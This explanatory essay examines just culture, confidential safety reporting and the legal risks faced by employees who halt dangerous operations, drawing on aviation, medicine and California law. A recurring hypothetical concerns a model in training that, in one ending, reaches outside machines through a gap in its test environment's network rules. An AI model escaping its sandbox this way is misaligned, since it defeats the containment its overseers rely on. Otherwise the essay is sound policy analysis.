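# Just culture and legal protection for employees who stop dangerous operations

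## What an employee risks by stopping an operation

Just culture is a way of responding to mistakes at work that judges people by the quality of their choices, not by how much harm resulted. It is one of several protections for people who notice a danger at work and act on it, along with confidential reporting systems, legal rights to refuse dangerous work, stop-work authority (a standing permission for workers to halt work they think unsafe) and laws against retaliation (dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm by an employer against a worker for acting). Most of these protections developed in industries such as aviation, medicine, mining and construction. They now matter to companies that develop artificial intelligence, where an employee may have to decide whether to stop a model that seems to be behaving dangerously, on evidence that may well turn out to be wrong.

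Stopping an operation costs the employer money, and the employee who stopped it has to answer for that cost, often before anyone knows whether the danger was real. No single protection covers all four risks the employee faces: blame if the alarm was false, retaliation by an employer who wanted the work to continue, legal liability for the loss, and a damaged reputation among colleagues and future employers.

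### Report, refusal and halt

A worker who sees a danger can report it, refuse to work, or halt the operation, and people easily confuse the three. Reporting means telling someone, inside or outside the organisation, while the work goes on. Refusing means declining one's own part of the work because it is dangerous or unlawful. Halting means stopping an operation that other people are also running. An operator who smells gas in a chemical plant is reporting when he phones the shift supervisor, refusing when he won't enter the building, and halting when he presses the shutdown button and forty other people have to stop work.

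In practice, refusing work, stopping it and reporting a danger overlap. If the only crane driver on a site refuses to lift, the site stops. Almost every halt also comes with a report, since whoever stops the work has to explain why. An employer can therefore welcome the report but dismiss the worker for the halt, so a law that protects only reports may not help much. SB 53, California's statute on the largest AI models, has been in force since January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes its whistleblower part as protection for people who disclose dangers to regulators or to their employer. It is less clear whether such a statute protects someone who not only reports a danger but also stops the work.

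A halt also leaves the worker more exposed than a report or a refusal does. Someone who reports a danger hands the decision to somebody else, and a refusal usually takes only one worker off the job. A halt stops everyone's work immediately, and an accountant can calculate the loss by the end of the day, but the harm it prevented does not appear in the accounts. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about process improvement in companies, but its title describes the position of someone who halts work just as well.

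Stopping is not always hard, though. Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, followed repair crews at a water utility in a three-month field study and found that they often stopped jobs. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, usually because another crew had better tools or more people. Nobody asked them to justify it. The crews who talked most about the drawbacks of stopping came from the most remote depot, where they tended to hear what had become of the jobs they gave up. Crews also carried on with an urgent job when no replacement was available. The study covered only six repair crews and ten operators at one utility, so it is limited evidence on its own. What these crews did was also closer to refusing a job than to halting an operation, because the job went back to a dispatcher and somebody else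 finished it. When an employee halts an operation that has no substitute, the conditions that made stopping easy for these crews are missing.

### The example engineer

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over weeks or months, large numbers of specialised chips adjust the model's numerical parameters, called weights. Later stages use a method called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Many of these tasks have the model issue commands on computers inside a closed test environment, so a model still in training could reach other systems if that environment is not fully sealed. Engineers save copies of the weights at intervals and can restart a stopped run from the latest copy, so the main losses from a stop are time and unused chip capacity.

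SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

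In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an engineer works in California for a large frontier developer. One night, monitoring alerts suggest that a model in training is reaching systems outside its test environment. The alerts could also come from a fault in the monitoring, and she has no quick way to tell. She estimates a one in five chance that they are real and stops the run. It stays down for 48 hours while her colleagues investigate, at a cost of $3 million, or $62,500 an hour.

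In one ending, the danger is real, and investigators find that the model had been sending requests to outside machines through a gap in the network rules. They close the gap and restart the run. Because nobody was hurt and nobody can show that anyone would have been, a manager who disliked the delay can still argue that the model would have done little harm.

In the other ending, a monitoring tool had mislabelled an internal server as external, and the model never left its environment. The company has lost two days and $3 million, and the only benefit is a corrected label.

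Whether she was right to stop depends on how much damage an escape would do. Suppose a real escape would do damage worth H, and the halt would prevent all of it. With a 20% chance that the escape is real, the halt saves 0.2 × H on average. It costs $3 million, so it is worthwhile whenever H exceeds $15 million. For comparison, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If one in sixty real escapes did $1 billion of damage, her halt was worth its cost, even without counting any smaller harms.

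Suppose a false alarm harms the employee's own career by an amount b and a confirmed danger helps it by g. With a 20% chance that the danger is real, she gains on average only if 0.2 × g is larger than 0.8 × b, so g must be more than four times b. Employees seldom get that much credit for preventing a disaster. A halt can therefore be worth the risk for the company and the public but not for the employee who calls it. The protections mostly reduce b, and hardly any raise g.

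### Blame for a false alarm

Blame, unlike retaliation, can be sincere. The engineer's manager may not want to punish anyone but still believe, once the mislabelled server comes to light, that a calmer person would have checked first. A safety writer for IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, says one reason construction workers don't use their authority to stop a job is that the supervisor may later call the stop an overreaction. Dekker, a researcher on human error, discusses the same problem in wildland firefighting. He describes "sacrificing decisions", in which people give up part of the goal for safety, and how others might avoid second-guessing those decisions in hindsight.

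Just-culture rules address the risk of blame, since under them an employee is judged by what she knew when she acted. Confidential reporting systems also address blame, but for people who report. A halt can hardly be confidential, because everyone working on the operation sees it stop and the system log shows whose account gave the command.

Stop-work policies usually imply that employees won't be blamed for stopping work in good faith. Havinga and colleagues cite the safety researcher David Woods for the stronger claim that organisations must back people who stop work even when the decision turns out to be wrong. They also point out that many policies turn the permission to stop into a duty, often with a signed pledge, and that after an accident the employer can hold a worker to account for not having stopped. An engineer under such a policy could be blamed for a false alarm if she stops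 the run and for negligence if she doesn't.

### Retaliation and at-will employment

An employer may retaliate whether or not the danger was real, because it may resent the delay in either case. The at-will rule is the starting point for what the employer may lawfully do. In California, either side may end employment that has no fixed term, under Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024). Baker Donelson (2023), a law firm, cites the 1988 decision in *Foley v. Interactive Data* for the presumption that a job is at-will unless an express agreement sets its length or the grounds for dismissal. An employer can dismiss an at-will employee without cause or warning.

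This puts the engineer in a weaker position than many readers outside the United States would expect. Her employer may dismiss her for a poor reason or for none, as long as the real reason isn't one the law forbids, so she can't defend her job by showing that the halt was sensible. *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, from the state's chamber of commerce (CalChamber), says that employers may do so, but that at-will status alone doesn't protect them against most claims of discrimination, harassment or retaliation.

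Anti-retaliation statutes and rights to refuse dangerous work are exceptions to the at-will rule. Each statute covers a list of acts, known as protected activity. An employee who stops an operation has a claim if the law protects that act and her employer retaliates. Otherwise, unless her contract gives her more protection, the at-will rule allows her employer to fire her for it.

### Legal liability

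The company could in principle seek the $3 million from the engineer, because *CA Lab Code Section 2865* (Public.Law) makes an employee liable for harm from a "culpable degree of negligence". When a company asked how to classify the loss of a very expensive piece of equipment, the California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement (1993) answered that the price was not the deciding factor, and that gross negligence means the want of even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. An engineer who weighed an alert and acted on a one-in-five chance of a real escape falls far short of that definition.

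The company would also have trouble taking the money out of her pay. An adviser to employers who asked the California Department of Industrial Relations (2003) about three accidents in a company vehicle already accepted that no employer may deduct for simple negligence. The state's wage orders did allow deductions for gross negligence and for a "dishonest or willful act", and a halt is deliberate. But in the 1993 letter, the agency warned that courts might strike down even those deductions, and told employers to sue for damages instead. It also quoted a state supreme court ruling that an employer can't make an employee the guarantor of its business losses. These letters are old and give an agency's opinion, which a court need not follow. Still, both weigh against deductions, and a company would be unlikely to recover much of $3 million from one engineer in any case.

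An employee sued for stopping an operation could spend more on her defense than she would owe if she lost. *California Labor Code Section 2802* (Justia, 2023) requires an employer to cover the losses an employee incurs in doing her job. If a customer sued her over a late product, the company would have to pay her lawyers, win or lose, provided she had acted within the scope of her job. But a California appellate court has held that the section doesn't cover a suit by the employer, even when the employee wins. *California Appellate Court Rejects Automatic Attorneys' Fees to an Employee*, by Sarchet, Wiseman and Ostrem, describes the 2011 case, in which an employer sued its technology director and dropped its claims just before trial. The court refused his request for about $90,000 in legal fees.

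An employee can face criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute against hacking. In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (Costa, 2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted over 600 files, disabled backups and left his employer with more than $130,000 in costs. Thomas argued that he had not acted "without authorization" because his job gave him full access to the system and sometimes required him to delete files. The court disagreed, holding that the test is whether he had permission for that particular act of damage. The statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

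On a broad reading, an engineer who stops a training run for two days intentionally makes a program unavailable, so her legal safety depends on whether she had permission. Costa contrasts sabotage with taking a system offline for maintenance, which impairs it briefly for its long-term benefit, and an openly explained safety halt looks far more like maintenance. Thomas had also disabled the alerts that would have exposed him, used a colleague's credentials and fled to Brazil. A prosecution of the engineer seems very unlikely, and the ruling doesn't bind courts in California anyway. Its narrow lesson for her is that being technically able to stop a run doesn't give her permission to stop it. Her legal position is weaker if company rules reserve the decision for a director than if a written stop-work policy names her role. Such a policy would also support her claim to have her legal costs covered,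 which depends on showing that the halt was part of her job.

### Standing among colleagues and future employers

Employees hesitate to stop work partly for reasons other than formal punishment. Besides fear of punishment, the University of Delaware's *Stopping Work Safety Talk* lists not wanting to cause conflict, slow the work down, or look scared or like a "snitch". In an article by SHRM, the association of human-resources managers, a speaker named Bertolet adds being new to the crew and hearing from colleagues that they have always done the job this way. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018), in *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, concluded from focus groups that stopping work depends on the surrounding conditions as well as individual willingness.

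Employees may also hesitate to act when nobody else does. The IRMI commentary cites experiments by the psychologists Darley and Latané. In one, 70 percent of people helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, but only about 40 percent did when others were present. If a dozen engineers receive the same alert and none reacts, their calm looks like evidence that nothing is wrong, and anyone who raises the alarm risks looking foolish in front of the others.

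Stop-work authority comes closest to protecting employees from this part of the risk. Workers in the focus groups found that they could cite a policy as their reason for stopping, which makes the act less personal, but it is doubtful how much this helps. Bertolet wants the authority to come with immunity from all negative repercussions, but no employer can control what colleagues think. The IRMI writer met a safety manager who credited such a policy with his company's better safety record but could not recall anyone stopping work in his roughly ten years there.

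Legal protection is harder to enforce against future employers. Few companies train models above the SB 53 threshold, and people move between them, so their staff could easily hear about the engineer who cost her last company $3 million over a mislabelled server before she applies. If one of those companies turns her down, she will probably never learn why, which leaves her with little evidence to take to court.

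## How confidential, non-punitive reporting systems work

People who make a mistake at work often know more about it than anyone else, and they have the most to lose by describing it. Confidential, non-punitive reporting systems try to obtain that knowledge by hiding the reporter's name, promising not to punish what the reporter discloses, or both. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by aviation safety specialists in GAIN Working Group E, argues that measures against human error work only if people are willing to report their own errors.

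Many of these systems copy the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details on to other airlines' pilots.

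### The path of one report

A first officer who realises after landing that his crew descended below their assigned altitude can send ASRS a report online or by post. So can the captain, the controller, a flight attendant, a mechanic or a dispatcher. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a circular from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out the rules and also opens the scheme to "any other person".

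A pilot's report goes to NASA, which has no power over the pilot's certificate. The FAA started its own reporting programme in April 1975 but decided that people would report more freely to another agency, and signed an agreement with NASA that August. The FAA has agreed not to ask for the reports, and NASA has agreed not to release them. A federal regulation also bars the FAA from using a report, or anything derived from it, in enforcement action, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. The analysts include active and retired pilots as well as retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

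Each form sent to NASA has an identification strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst screens the report for crimes and accidents and can use the strip to phone the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. The analyst deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people mentioned. NASA can then add the remaining text to a public database, publish it in a newsletter, or use it to alert an organisation that can fix the problem. It issued 36 such alerts in February 2026.

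By the end of this process, NASA no longer has the first officer's name, so it cannot leak it. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA took it over. The first officer can use the returned strip to prove that he filed a report.

### When the FAA waives a penalty

Hiding his name won't help the first officer if a controller has already told the FAA about the descent. The FAA can open a case on that evidence and find that he broke the rules. But it treats the filing of a report as a sign of a "constructive attitude", and it will neither fine him nor suspend his certificate if he meets four conditions:

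- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement case has found him in violation of the aviation statutes or regulations in the five years before the event.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

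The FAA may still record a finding of violation. As the third condition is worded, that finding would rule out another waiver for five years, so a pilot can file any number of reports but can't count on escaping a penalty twice in that time. One report also doesn't cover the whole crew. Pilots had been filing on behalf of themselves and a colleague, but officials replied that only the person named on the strip is eligible, according to *NASA Clarifies Its Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Gilbert, 2007). The waiver also has weaker legal backing than the confidentiality. A regulation bars the FAA from using the reports, but the waiver is enforcement policy, and the circular that sets it out is expressly not legally binding.

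A pilot who deliberately broke a rule loses the waiver of penalties, but the report stays confidential. Someone who reports a crime or an accident loses both protections. NASA sends these reports, with the name attached, to the FAA and also to the Department of Justice for a crime or the accident investigators for an accident. The accident exclusion fits poorly with just culture, because two pilots can make the same innocent mistake and the waiver covers only the one who avoided an accident.

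The waiver applies only to the FAA's own penalties. The circular does not stop an airline from disciplining the first officer if it learns of the descent from its own data. The FAA lists action by an employer among the factors it weighs when choosing a penalty.

### Airlines, European law and hospitals

An airline that runs an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) sets up a committee with members from the company, the FAA and usually the employees' union. The committee decides whether to accept each report. If it does, the reporter can normally expect retraining or some other correction instead of a penalty from either the company or the FAA.

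The FAA needs to take part because an airline can't make promises on the regulator's behalf. Alaska Airlines, whose policy GAIN Working Group E reproduced, ran a separate error-reporting scheme only for staff without FAA certificates, because it could not grant certificated staff immunity in all cases. The employee's supervisor decided whether a report qualified, but needed the safety division's agreement to reject one. An employee could lose protection after a "series of errors", defined as "anything over one", that showed a general lack of care.

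In Europe, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs the reporting of safety events in civil aviation, gives staff legal protection against their employers. Under *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, in the version that the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, an employer may not subject staff or contractors to "any prejudice" on the basis of what a reporter disclosed. This protects the people mentioned in a report as well as its author. It does not cover wilful misconduct or manifest, serious disregard of an obvious risk. Because the ban is tied to the information that the reporter supplied, it also seems to allow an employer to act if it can show that it learned of the error some other way.

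Under a third arrangement, created by the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, American hospitals can send reports of errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that analyses them. Under U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* (2010), those reports are privileged, so a patient who sues can't obtain them and a licensing board can't admit them as evidence against a doctor. A criminal court can obtain them only after a judge examines them in private and finds that they contain evidence of a crime, matter to the case and aren't reasonably available elsewhere. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly reveals an identifiable report faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each act.

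The Act also forbids a hospital to dismiss a worker, refuse a promotion or give a bad credentialing review because that worker reported in good faith. The worker can sue for reinstatement and back pay. But this protection covers only the report, so a hospital that finds the same mistake in a patient's chart may still discipline the nurse who made it. A U.S. Senate bill, the *Patient Safety and Whistleblower Protections Act*, would make retaliation easier to prove by presuming it when an employer acts against a health worker within 180 days of a report, unless the employer rebuts this.

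The privilege can also work against an employee. In *Tinal v. Norton Healthcare* (2015), a worker who was suing a hospital for discrimination asked for its records of errors attributed to her, including any in which a patient received too much oxycodone. The hospital refused, citing the privilege. A worker who believes her employer exaggerated her mistakes, or forgave the same ones in others, may need the records that the Act keeps out of court.

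### Denmark's change of law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of the reports it held. In *Learning from Incidents*, Christensen (2007), a director at the regulator, recorded that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2000, the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television what kept his members from reporting, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law to give a strong guarantee of confidentiality.

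The new law made reporting compulsory and set a fine for failing to report. In return, a controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law exempts the reports from freedom of information requests and makes it an offence to reveal who wrote them.

Danish controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change. In the first year after it, they filed 980, according to GAIN Working Group E. Reports of losses of separation, in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

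Total reports rose about 65-fold, but reports of losses of separation rose only about threefold. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously left about two out of three unreported. About 19 of every 20 reports in the new total were of other events, such as small deviations and technical faults, which controllers had hardly reported before. Reports from pilots, who already had a reporting form, rose less, by just over 75 percent according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in 2007, so the effect lasted.

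It is hard to say how much of this was due to immunity, because Parliament introduced the duty to report at the same time. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also set up a department of six investigators and recording specialists, let controllers report electronically, and told them what came of their reports. The falls in reporting are better evidence that fear matters, because the main change in those cases was that reporters became more exposed. Besides the Danish halving, reports fell in the Netherlands after a 1998 incident in which a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned its take-off at Amsterdam because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly at fault but did not punish them. Moxon reported that controllers' reports then dropped by 50 percent. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern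 more widely, with reports multiplying when a system becomes confidential and collapsing when a court threatens to expose the reporters.

Even the Danish immunity has limits. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), investigators may give management a reporter's name if the event suggests that he is no longer competent, and the employer may then retrain him, restrict the positions he works or withdraw his certification. These measures are supposed to protect safety, not to punish, but a controller who loses his certification is affected in much the same way whatever the purpose. Dekker, whose book on just culture is reviewed in Darby's *Line Drawing* (2012), warns that staff will quickly see any retraining after an incident as a penalty.

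### What report counts can show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists 106,087 reports for 2023, and by April 2026 NASA said the system usually received more than 10,000 a month. This increase does not show that danger has grown or that the system works.

The number of reports equals the number of events multiplied by the share that staff report. If 1,000 events happen in a year and staff report 10 percent, the system receives 100 reports. If safety then improves so that only 500 events happen, and staff report 40 percent, it receives 200, twice as many reports from half as many events. GAIN Working Group E therefore advises treating a rise in reports as a healthy sign, which seems right just after a reform like Denmark's. The advice is less useful once a system has settled down, because a rise may then mean that more is going wrong.

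A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret as a rise. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects ASAP reports from charter operators, and its monthly count fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) offered the season, better compliance and training as possible explanations, but added that members might just be reporting less. At the end of the year, the foundation called the decline encouraging but promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

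Denmark's regulator had the same difficulty showing results. After a campaign in late 2002 against runway incursions, when an aircraft or vehicle enters a runway without permission, reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003 and then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen presented this as gradual improvement, and it may well have been. But the campaign probably also taught pilots to recognise and report incursions, which would explain the rise, and a later loss of interest in reporting could explain part of the fall. To separate changes in incursions from changes in reporting, the regulator would need a count that doesn't depend on willingness to report, such as one from radar.

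People also switch between reporting channels. Between 2001 and 2011, US controllers sent as many as 1,689 reports a year directly to ASRS. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, direct reports fell to 56 in 2011 after the FAA gave controllers their own version of ASAP, which was taking in thousands of reports a year. Anyone who looked only at direct reports would have wrongly concluded that controllers had nearly stopped reporting. ASRS totals can also overstate how many reports people send directly to NASA, because companies it works with can transfer their own safety reports to it electronically.

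Staff may still be afraid even when the number of reports is high. Christensen lists fear of the consequences as one of several influences on reporting, along with whether people know the system, find it easy to use and see any value in it. A better form can therefore raise the count without reducing fear. Fear can also prompt reports. In Denmark, a controller might report because he fears the fine for not reporting. Because the ASRS waiver can protect pilots from a penalty, a pilot who suspects that the FAA already knows about his mistake has a strong reason to file within ten days, and some of those 120,000 reports a year exist because pilots are afraid of the regulator.

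### What the engineer could use

In the ending where the alarm was false, a system like ASRS would suit the colleague who mislabelled the server better than the engineer who stopped the training run. His error was inadvertent and hurt nobody, and he can report it afterwards. If company rules reserved the decision to stop the run for a director, the engineer broke them on purpose, and a waiver modelled on the FAA's would exclude her because its first condition is that the violation was inadvertent.

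Removing her name from a later account would not hide her identity either, because a frontier developer may see only one such halt in a year. The European and hospital rules would also not protect her from her main risk. Her manager learned of the halt from the system log, not her report, so he can say he is disciplining her for stopping the run rather than for reporting it.

Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs) come closer to what an employee who stops a dangerous operation needs, because the employer gives up sole control over the outcome before anything goes wrong. An AI developer could do the same by letting a committee that includes staff representatives review each halt. But the FAA's seat on an ASAP committee matters because the FAA issues aviation workers' certificates. No agency certifies AI engineers, so the company would have to bind itself voluntarily.

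Reporting could help the engineer more before the halt than after it. Suppose another engineer had seen the same alert six weeks earlier, traced it to a mislabelled server, corrected only that label and told nobody. If engineers had reported such cases, she might have learned that 49 out of 50 alerts of this kind come from labelling faults. She would then have put the chance of a real escape at 2 percent instead of 20, and a $3 million halt would have been worthwhile only if an escape threatened more than $150 million of damage, instead of $15 million. She might have checked the labels first. If the reports had instead described real escapes, she would have had a stronger case for stopping and evidence to show her manager afterwards.

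SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which could carry some of these reports, but only within each company. Similarly, the airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 warned only its own pilots.

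## How just culture decides who is to blame

Confidentiality can't protect an employee when the employer already knows who made a mistake or stopped the work. The employee's protection then depends on how the employer judges the act. Just-culture rules try to make that judgement fair and predictable.

In *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997), a chapter of his book on organisational accidents, the psychologist James Reason argued that punishing every unsafe act would be unfair and would discourage people from reporting. He thought a blanket amnesty would also be unfair, because a few acts, such as sabotage or working drunk, deserve punishment, and staff would lose respect for an employer who ignored them. Reason wanted employers to encourage people to share safety information, and even reward them for it, while making clear which behaviour was unacceptable.

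In 1978 the English judge Lord Denning ruled that, in some highly skilled jobs, a single lapse can justify dismissal. The psychologist James Reason answered that every pilot and control-room operator makes mistakes, so by that standard all of them should eventually lose their jobs.

David Marx, an engineer who later took a law degree, applied just culture to American hospitals in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001), a primer for health care executives. The European Union later defined just culture in its aviation reporting law, Regulation 376/2014, as one in which staff "are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions" that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated". Finland's transport regulator, Traficom, uses the same words for its national definition in *Just culture*.

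### Reason's questions

The legal definition doesn't explain how to tell an honest mistake from gross negligence. Reason offered a decision tree for this. It starts from an accident, or from a serious incident that nearly became one, and investigators apply it separately to each unsafe act that contributed:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it is probably sabotage or another crime, and a matter for the courts.
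2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, the blame is heavy, though less so if the drugs were for a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the breach may be reckless. Otherwise the fault lies mostly with the system.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same? If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, investigators ask whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains it, and consider negligence only if none of them does.
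5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? This doesn't add to the blame for the latest error, but it may point to a need for training or a different job.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. Investigators ask whether someone from the same field with similar qualifications and experience would have acted differently, given how events looked at the time. Reason also suggested asking the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't have made the same mistake.

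A person who fails the test isn't always to blame. A technician's faulty wiring of a signal box contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. He failed the test because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But he was hardworking and largely self-taught, and the official inquiry traced his bad habits to a lack of training and supervision. His error counts as largely blameless on Reason's tree.

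Reason estimated from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Investigators on Britain's railways use a similar procedure. Network Rail's *A Guide to Using the Fair Culture Flowchart* sets out four tests, which cover deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. Investigators can repeat the tests if new information appears.

### Marx's classes

Marx began by describing how employers already punished mistakes. Until shortly before he wrote, a Texas hospital gave nurses points for each medication error. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job, and a patient's death alone added 70. Marx calculated that a drunk nurse who harmed nobody might get 10 to 20 points, while a well-meaning nurse whose patient died would get 80 or more.

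Two of his examples show the difference the choice of rule makes. In one, a hospital worker took blood samples and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station instead of the bedside, because the lights were annoying the patient. She put that patient's label on somebody else's tube, and the patient had a bad reaction to the wrong blood. In the other, a technologist who didn't want to speak to her supervisor skipped a required second check and forged a colleague's initials, but the blood she issued was correct.

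An employer who looks only at harm would punish the first worker but not the second, while one who punishes every deliberate breach of a rule would punish both. Marx preferred to judge people by the risk they knowingly took, and by that standard only the technologist is to blame. He also warned that punishing all deliberate breaches would stop people from admitting them. At one American airline, employees had knowingly broken company policy in more than half of maintenance mishaps.

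The primer listed four kinds of blameworthy conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional rule violation. By 2007, when Marx gave the interview published as PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he had reduced them to three classes. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, from an American patient-safety organisation, matches each with a response:

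| Class | What the person did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Made an unintended slip, lapse or mistake | Console the person and fix the system |
| At-risk behaviour | Chose to take a risk without seeing it, or wrongly thought it insignificant or justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Consider discipline |

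Breaking a rule on purpose doesn't by itself make someone reckless in this scheme, because recklessness depends on what the person knew about the danger. Marx said in the interview that some breaches of policy are the right thing to do, because no set of rules fits every case.

### The engineer's two choices

Reason's tree doesn't fit the engineer's halt well if the alarm was false, because there was no accident or near miss to start from. Suppose her manager treats the $3 million loss as the incident and applies the tree's questions to it. Read literally, they put her in the same category as a saboteur, because she meant to stop the run and knew it would cost money. A sensible investigator would rule out sabotage because she foresaw the loss without wanting it.

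If company rules allowed only a director to order a halt, the employee also knowingly broke a procedure. Whether she is to blame then depends on whether that procedure was workable. If the director didn't answer the phone for an hour while a model might have been reaching outside systems, the procedure was unworkable and the fault lies with the company's system. If the director would have answered at once, the decision tree classes her halt as a possible reckless violation.

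Without such a rule, she faces the substitution test, which excuses people for doing what a comparable colleague would have done and so works against someone who acts when nobody else does. If eleven other engineers received the same alert and let the run continue, a comparable colleague would probably not have stopped it, so she fails. If her training was adequate, the tree then classes her halt as a possible negligent error.

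Now suppose she had let the run continue because a monitoring fault seemed more likely, and the model really was reaching outside machines. This time there is an incident to investigate. She meant to leave the run going but didn't intend the harm. Unless a policy clearly required her to stop, she broke no procedure, and a general rule to stop unsafe work is hard to apply to a one in five chance of danger. The other eleven engineers made the same choice, so she passes the substitution test and is blameless.

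With the same alert and the same odds, Reason's tree can therefore blame her for stopping and excuse her for carrying on.

Marx's classes treat the failure to halt more strictly, at least on paper. If she wrongly thought the risk was insignificant, her choice was at-risk behaviour and calls for coaching. If she believed there was a 20 percent chance of an escape that could do enormous damage, and had no good reason to wait, it was reckless. In practice, what colleagues do still matters, because *ISMP on Just Culture* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2021) distinguishes the two classes by asking how likely it is that anyone else in the organisation would have made the same choice.

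The halt doesn't fit neatly into any of the three classes. It was deliberate, so it wasn't a human error, and she risked only the company's money. A manager who thinks she overreacted could call it at-risk behaviour and coach her, and she would learn to wait longer next time. A harsher manager could call it reckless. In the policy that Marx's primer recommends as a good example, an airline promises not to blame staff for honest mistakes, but makes an exception for reckless disregard of "significant economic harm to the company".

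Patient Safety Solutions reports that Marx had expanded his list to five classes by 2019. One addition, knowingly causing harm, is "sometimes justified" and better describes what she did, but it doesn't specify when a halt is justified.

### A rule for good-faith halts

These procedures were built for errors, so a company that wants its staff to stop dangerous work needs an added rule for halts. It could start from a British Airways policy, quoted by Reason, under which the airline would consider discipline over a reported incident only where "no reasonably prudent employee" with the same training and experience would have taken the action or risk. An employee meets this standard if any sensible colleague might have done the same, whereas the substitution test depends on what a typical colleague would do. An engineer who stops a run that only one good engineer in twelve would have stopped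 therefore fails the substitution test but meets the British Airways standard.

A rule on stopping operations could protect any employee who honestly believed there was a real chance of serious harm, had evidence that might have led a reasonable engineer to stop, and openly explained the decision right afterwards. The rule would have to override any procedure that reserves the decision for someone who can't be reached in time, and bar employers from disciplining the employee over the cost of the delay. It would not protect an employee who faked an alert to delay a rival team's model.

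The rule would also need to deal with repeated false alarms. The New Zealand CAA, the country's aviation regulator, allows punishment for repeated at-risk behaviour, and a manager applying Reason's fifth question could send someone with a poor record for retraining. But an engineer who stops runs whenever the chance of danger is one in five will be wrong four times out of five. If she halts three runs, all three will be false alarms about half the time (0.8³ = 51 percent), even if every halt was justified by the risk. Ten false alarms in a row would happen only about 11 percent of the time, so a long record of false alarms gives her manager a reason to check whether she overestimates danger.

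Another possible measure is to thank employees soon after they stop an operation. According to Reason's summary of research on rewards and punishments, rewards change behaviour best when they come soon after the act, while delayed punishment generally breeds resentment without improving behaviour. The investigation of the engineer's halt took 48 hours. If her manager thanked her on the first morning, before anyone knew whether the alarm was real, the thanks would reward her decision rather than its outcome.

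### Who draws the line

Someone has to decide how even a carefully worded rule applies. British Airways reserved that decision for itself with the words "in the Company's opinion". Dekker considers the question of who decides to be the main problem with just culture. In a passage Darby quotes, he calls it "really quite useless" to advise organisations to sort behaviour into errors, at-risk acts and recklessness, because somebody still has to do the sorting and gains power by doing it.

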